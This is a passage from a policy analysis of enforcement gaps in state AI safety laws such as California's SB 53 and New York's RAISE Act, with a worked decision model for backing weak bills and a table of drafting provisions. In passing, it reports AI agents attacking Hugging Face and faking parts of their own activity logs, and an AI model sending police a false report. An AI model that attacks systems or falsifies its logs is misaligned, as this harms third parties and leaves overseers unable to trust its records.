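The two sides also disagree about how helpful OpenAI has been. Bonta says the company answered subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reported this as an accusation of obstruction. If the accusation is true, it shows how little a state can find out without a right to inspect, even from a company under public pressure. Suing helps because a judge can then order OpenAI to hand over documents and let the state question its staff under oath.

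A lawsuit filed four days earlier gives some support to OpenAI's complaint that it was singled out. Four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same law, asking only for a court order. Their filing, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), includes incidents involving other companies' models, such as the false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. The law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. Campaign groups have been able to meet this requirement since 2023, when the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can qualify if it had to divert staff time to deal with the practice it is suing over.

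Much of the nonprofits' evidence consists of the companies' own statements about danger. The nonprofits quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about a quarter. They also quote a warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Bonta similarly argues that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable because OpenAI had long warned about AI-powered cyberattacks.

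These quotations may be fair evidence, but using them in court could make companies less candid. Developers whose warnings and detailed assurances become exhibits may warn less and publish fewer details, while California's transparency laws depend on companies being specific about both. How much the lawsuits discourage this will depend on what the judges punish. If OpenAI loses because a specific claim about monitoring was false, other developers will have reason to monitor properly or stop making the claim, though SB 53 limits how much they can leave out. If it loses mainly because it had admitted that its models were dangerous, the safest course for its rivals will be to admit less.

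## Choosing whether to support, amend or oppose a bill without enforcement

Anyone taking a position on a weak bill doesn't know whether legislators would replace it with a stronger law if it passed, or pass the stronger law anyway if it failed. A short calculation shows which estimates the choice depends on, though it won't settle the choice.

### A rule for deciding

The rule requires four estimates: the value of a strong law, the value of the weak one, and the chance of getting the strong law later if the weak one passes and if it doesn't.

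value of passing the weak bill = weak + chance if it passes × (strong − weak)

value of holding out = chance if it fails × strong

The first formula uses "strong − weak" because a strong law would replace the weak one and so add only the difference.

Suppose a strong law is worth 100 and a weak one 15, and the chance of getting a strong law later is 30% if the weak bill fails and 20% if it passes. Passing the bill is then worth 15 + 0.20 × 85 = 32, and holding out is worth 30, so the bill deserves support. If passing it cuts the chance of a strong law to 15%, passing is worth 27.75 and holding out is better. The two options are equal when the chance of a strong law after the weak bill passes is (30 − 15) ÷ 85, or about 17.6%.

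Nobody can estimate political odds to within a few percentage points, so 32 against 30 is effectively a tie. It may be easier to ask how much the weak law must be worth to justify supporting it. With chances of 30% and 20%, it must be worth at least 12.5% of the strong law's value, since (0.30 − 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.20) = 0.125.

That test is hard to meet for a law that mostly repeats what companies already do. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 this way, though it expects customers and investors to start asking for the same documents. Such a law must gain its 12.5 points by stopping companies from dropping the practice or by getting other companies to adopt it.

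If passing a weak bill doesn't lower the chance of a strong law, the bill is worth supporting whenever it does any good. The evidence on whether weak laws crowd out stronger ones or act as stepping stones to them therefore matters most for estimating how passage would change that chance.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule ignores harm done during the wait for a strong law. Suppose the strong law is worth 10 a year for ten years and the weak one 1.5, which gives the same totals of 100 and 15. If no strong law can start for three years, passing the weak bill is worth 4.5 during the wait and 0.20 × 70 + 0.80 × 10.5 = 22.4 afterwards, or 26.9 in all. Holding out is worth 0.30 × 70 = 21. The break-even chance of getting a strong law after passing the weak bill falls from 17.6% to about 10%, so the weak bill is now the better choice even if it cuts the chance of a strong law from 30% to 15%.

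Waits of this length are normal. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that California bills usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote to make them urgent. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would therefore take effect in January 2028, almost eighteen months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

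Some weak laws do harm, so their value is negative. A federal act that displaced stricter state laws could easily do harm. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that a rule nobody can enforce may be worse than none, because it creates an illusion of oversight or burdens only the companies that obey it. If the weak law is worth −5 and the other estimates stay the same, passing it is worth 16 and holding out is worth 30.

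The rule also assumes that the person using it can change the result, as a legislator with the deciding vote can. A campaign group that opposes a bill certain to pass only loses its influence over the text, so it should usually work on amendments instead.

Suppose an amendment would raise the weak law's value from 15 to 25 and the later chance of a strong law from 20% to 25%. The amended bill is worth 25 + 0.25 × 75 = 43.75, against 32 for the original and 30 for no bill. Demanding the amendment is worthwhile even if there is an 85% risk that the demand kills the bill, because the original is worth only 2 more than no bill.

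But a sponsor whose bill fails because of an ally's demands may not try again. If that cut the chance of a strong law after failure from 30% to 20%, the acceptable risk would fall to about 50%.

### What a drafter can ask for

The table lists nine additions that often come up in bargaining, with how politically difficult each usually is, what it allows later, and a real provision that uses it. Most of the wording comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the final text of the RAISE Act.

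| Addition | Political cost | What it makes possible later | A real provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record-keeping | Low; nobody outside sees the records | Subpoenas and lawsuits that still find evidence | SB 53: "shall retain the unredacted information for five years" |
| Reports to a named office | Moderate; companies fear leaks | Officials who learn the industry and can ask for more power | RAISE Act: report an incident "within seventy-two hours" |
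| Whistleblower protection | Moderate; companies fight over who is covered | Evidence of breaches that outsiders can't see | SB 53: staff "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" |
| Savings clause | Low, unless companies want a single set of rules | Enforcement through general law | SB 53: duties are "cumulative with any other duties" |
| Rulemaking power | High | Repairs without a new statute | RAISE Act: the office "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" |
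| Earmarked money | Moderate; the payers object, but budget committees don't | Staff whom a hostile budget can't easily remove | RAISE Act: developers pay "in pro rata shares" |
| Review date | Very low | A regular occasion to propose amendments | SB 53: recommendations by January 2027 "and annually thereafter" |
| Penalties that start on a trigger | Moderate; the cost is distant and may never arrive | Enforcement without another vote | US hazardous-waste law, 1984: untreated waste "shall be prohibited from land disposal" |
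| Private right of action | Very high | Enforcement without any agency | Illinois biometric law: people harmed "shall have a right of action" |

New York's provisions don't take effect until January 2027, so they have no results yet. California's have been in force for almost a year, and their first real test was the attack on Hugging Face.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the act. New York gives developers 72 hours to report instead of California's 15 days, but it defines an incident the same way, so its office probably wouldn't have received a report either. A drafter who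 can win only one change should widen the definition rather than shorten the deadline.

SB 53's review clause may not fix this. It requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates to three definitions, all concerning the models and companies the act covers, but not to the definition of a critical safety incident. Starting in 2028, New York's office must report every year on any updates it recommends to that state's whole act. California's sponsors could probably have used the broader wording without giving anything up.

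SB 53 requires developers to keep material they redact from a published document for five years. That period is useful because it is a year longer than the time limit for suits under California's Unfair Competition Law. But the rule doesn't cover test logs or internal messages about an incident unless the developer had put them in such a document. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents faked parts of their own activity logs, according to the METR findings that Mission Local reported. A better clause would cover test records and require the developer to store them where its models can't alter them.

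Whistleblowers have more protection than *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) suggested, because SB 53 leaves the state's general whistleblower law in place for employees outside the group it covers. A salesperson who reports that the company has broken the act therefore has some protection, but one who reports a danger that breaks no law probably doesn't, and neither do contractors. No public case has tested the new rights. From 2027, the attorney general must publish yearly summaries of employees' reports, which should at least show whether anyone uses the rights.

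The savings clause may already have been the most valuable line in SB 53. When California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November under older laws, the clause made it much harder for OpenAI to argue that SB 53 had replaced those laws. No court has ruled on the point yet.

California's sponsors lost the attorney general's rulemaking power during the bargaining over SB 53, but New York's legislators kept a version of that power. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports Governor Kathy Hochul's objection that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments made in response brought the act close to California's but still gave the Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules. Drafters elsewhere could offer the same trade, since an office that can write rules can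 supply the detail a governor finds missing.

The best evidence for earmarking enforcement money is California's privacy agency, which has a guaranteed budget and has fined national companies. New York's fees may be less secure, because only a handful of companies will pay them, and each will have a strong reason to dispute its fee.

**Triggers.** In 1984 Congress, impatient with the Environmental Protection Agency's delays over hazardous waste, gave the agency 66 months to finish treatment standards for a long list of wastes. It banned land disposal of any listed waste that still had no standard by then, so companies that relied on landfills needed the rules on time. The agency issued the last set in May 1990, on the deadline. Under the old section on toxic air pollutants, by contrast, a missed deadline had no consequences for industry.

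In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany wants legislators to use triggers and sliding scales so that duties grow as AI models become more powerful. AI companies have already made voluntary promises that work this way, but Skladany points out that these carry no penalties and don't bind every developer. A trigger based on how dangerous a model is would be harder to apply than a date, because someone has to test the model and companies will dispute the result. Legislators can also repeal a penalty before it takes effect, as Colorado's postponed law shows.

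Private suits under Illinois's biometric law led to a $50 million settlement with Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition database from billions of online photographs, as Curl and Rozenshtein recount. The people who sued received a stake in the company instead of cash, which shows that a small company may be unable to pay what a statute allows. Companies resist a private right to sue more than almost anything else in a bill. A narrow right is much easier to win, and SB 53 lets employees sue over retaliation. A training-data law could let an author sue only after a developer had ignored a written question about a particular book.

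### The case for leaving enforcement out

Dickinson argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that legislators who write rules for a new technology have to guess how it will develop, and that the detailed knowledge they need is scattered among thousands of people. Their mistakes last because agencies find rules so slow and legally risky to revise that they often leave outdated ones in place. Penalties make this worse, because companies will design products around a bad rule if breaking it is expensive. Dickinson would rather rely on old general laws against fraud and other harms, which judges can apply to new cases one at a time.

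The first serious incident fell outside California's definition of an incident within a year, which seems to support Dickinson. But legislators had considered a wider definition and narrowed it to satisfy opponents, as a California Assembly committee recorded at the time. Dickinson's argument is stronger against detailed technical standards than against a duty to report what went wrong, because that duty is useful however the technology develops.

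General law also has limits, because it usually acts after someone has been hurt and depends on the state or a victim finding out. Curl and Rozenshtein add that lawsuits work poorly for people who can't afford a lawyer or who have each lost only a little. They still see value in responding to harm as it appears, because a rule written in advance can easily be too broad for a technology with so many uses.

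The effect on small firms is a more serious concern. Mississippi requires social media platforms to verify users' ages. The small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon, another small rival to the big platforms, said it didn't have the means to comply. Dickinson uses the example to argue that strict rules entrench the largest companies. The R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* argues that even disclosure can do harm, because detailed reports could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses.

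For frontier models, thresholds limit state penalties to large developers, which addresses much of the concern about burdening small companies. Thresholds help less with hiring tools, because thousands of small employers use them. For those tools, a legislator can reasonably start with a duty that carries no fine, or with a cure period that expires.

Constitutional challenges give legislators another reason for caution. Federal courts have blocked election deepfake laws in California and Hawaii, reasoning that such broad laws could deter parody and satire. A blocked law protects nobody, and the ruling may set a precedent that makes similar laws harder to defend. Leaving out the penalty can make a law harder to challenge before anyone enforces it.

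Leaving enforcement out of a bill gives it only weak protection against a court challenge, as xAI's suit over AB 2013 showed. The deepfake laws failed mainly because they covered too much speech, and a smaller fine wouldn't have fixed that. A drafter worried about the courts should narrow the duty first.

The most persuasive argument is that governments should learn before they punish. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes an "evidence dilemma": legislators who act too early may lock in policies that don't work, but people may get hurt if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom's experts wrote after the SB 1047 veto. Because companies know the most about their own models, the state lets them design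 their precautions, requires them to disclose what they did, and checks what they disclose.

The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53 on similar grounds, arguing that it leaves room for experiment while still giving the state data. Heavy fines could undermine this by making companies less candid, and officials who don't yet know which precautions work may punish companies for the wrong choices.

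Singer and colleagues want California to go further than SB 53 by strengthening independent assessment and making sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Some of their contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives incident reports, so they know the field well but aren't all outsiders to it.

The first year gives the learning argument mixed support. Much of what the public learned about the Hugging Face attack came from investigators whom OpenAI chose to admit. They could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. This falls short of "trust but verify". A legislator persuaded by the learning argument should therefore be willing to leave out large fines but should insist on audits, inspections or wide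 reporting duties, because the state won't learn much from a bill that has none of them.

### Common mistakes

A large fine deters neither companies nor criminals if nobody is in a position to seek it, though analysts often treat a large fine on paper as enforcement. The expected-penalty formula gives equal weight to the size of a fine and the chance of a penalty, but research on crime suggests that people respond far more to the chance. Curl and Rozenshtein conclude that investing in detection may deter more than raising penalties. Companies may weigh the two factors more evenly than criminals do.

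A missing penalty alone is weak evidence of bad faith. SB 53 sets no fine for frontier developers below the revenue threshold, and its findings give the reason as "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They also say that those companies may need further legislation. A stated reason can hide another one, so the drafts and votes are still worth checking.

People can also easily misjudge a weak law by comparing it with the wrong alternative. After the Hugging Face attack, a former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by about two years, and Senator Wiener believes it would have covered the incident. Both may be right, but they are describing the consequences of Newsom's 2024 veto, not of passing SB 53 a year later. A fair judgement of SB 53 compares it with the bills that Newsom might have signed in 2025.

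Finally, analysts sometimes count a proposal as a law. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that after the attack, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up safety plans that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. A November press release, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), announced mandatory standards, independent oversight and power to order an emergency shutdown. These measures are recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. As Moses points out, the two audit laws he signed in 2026 don't require any developer to undergo an audit. Analysts can reasonably raise their estimate of the chance of a stronger law in California after these announcements, but should wait for a bill with votes behind it before treating the enforcement gap as closed.
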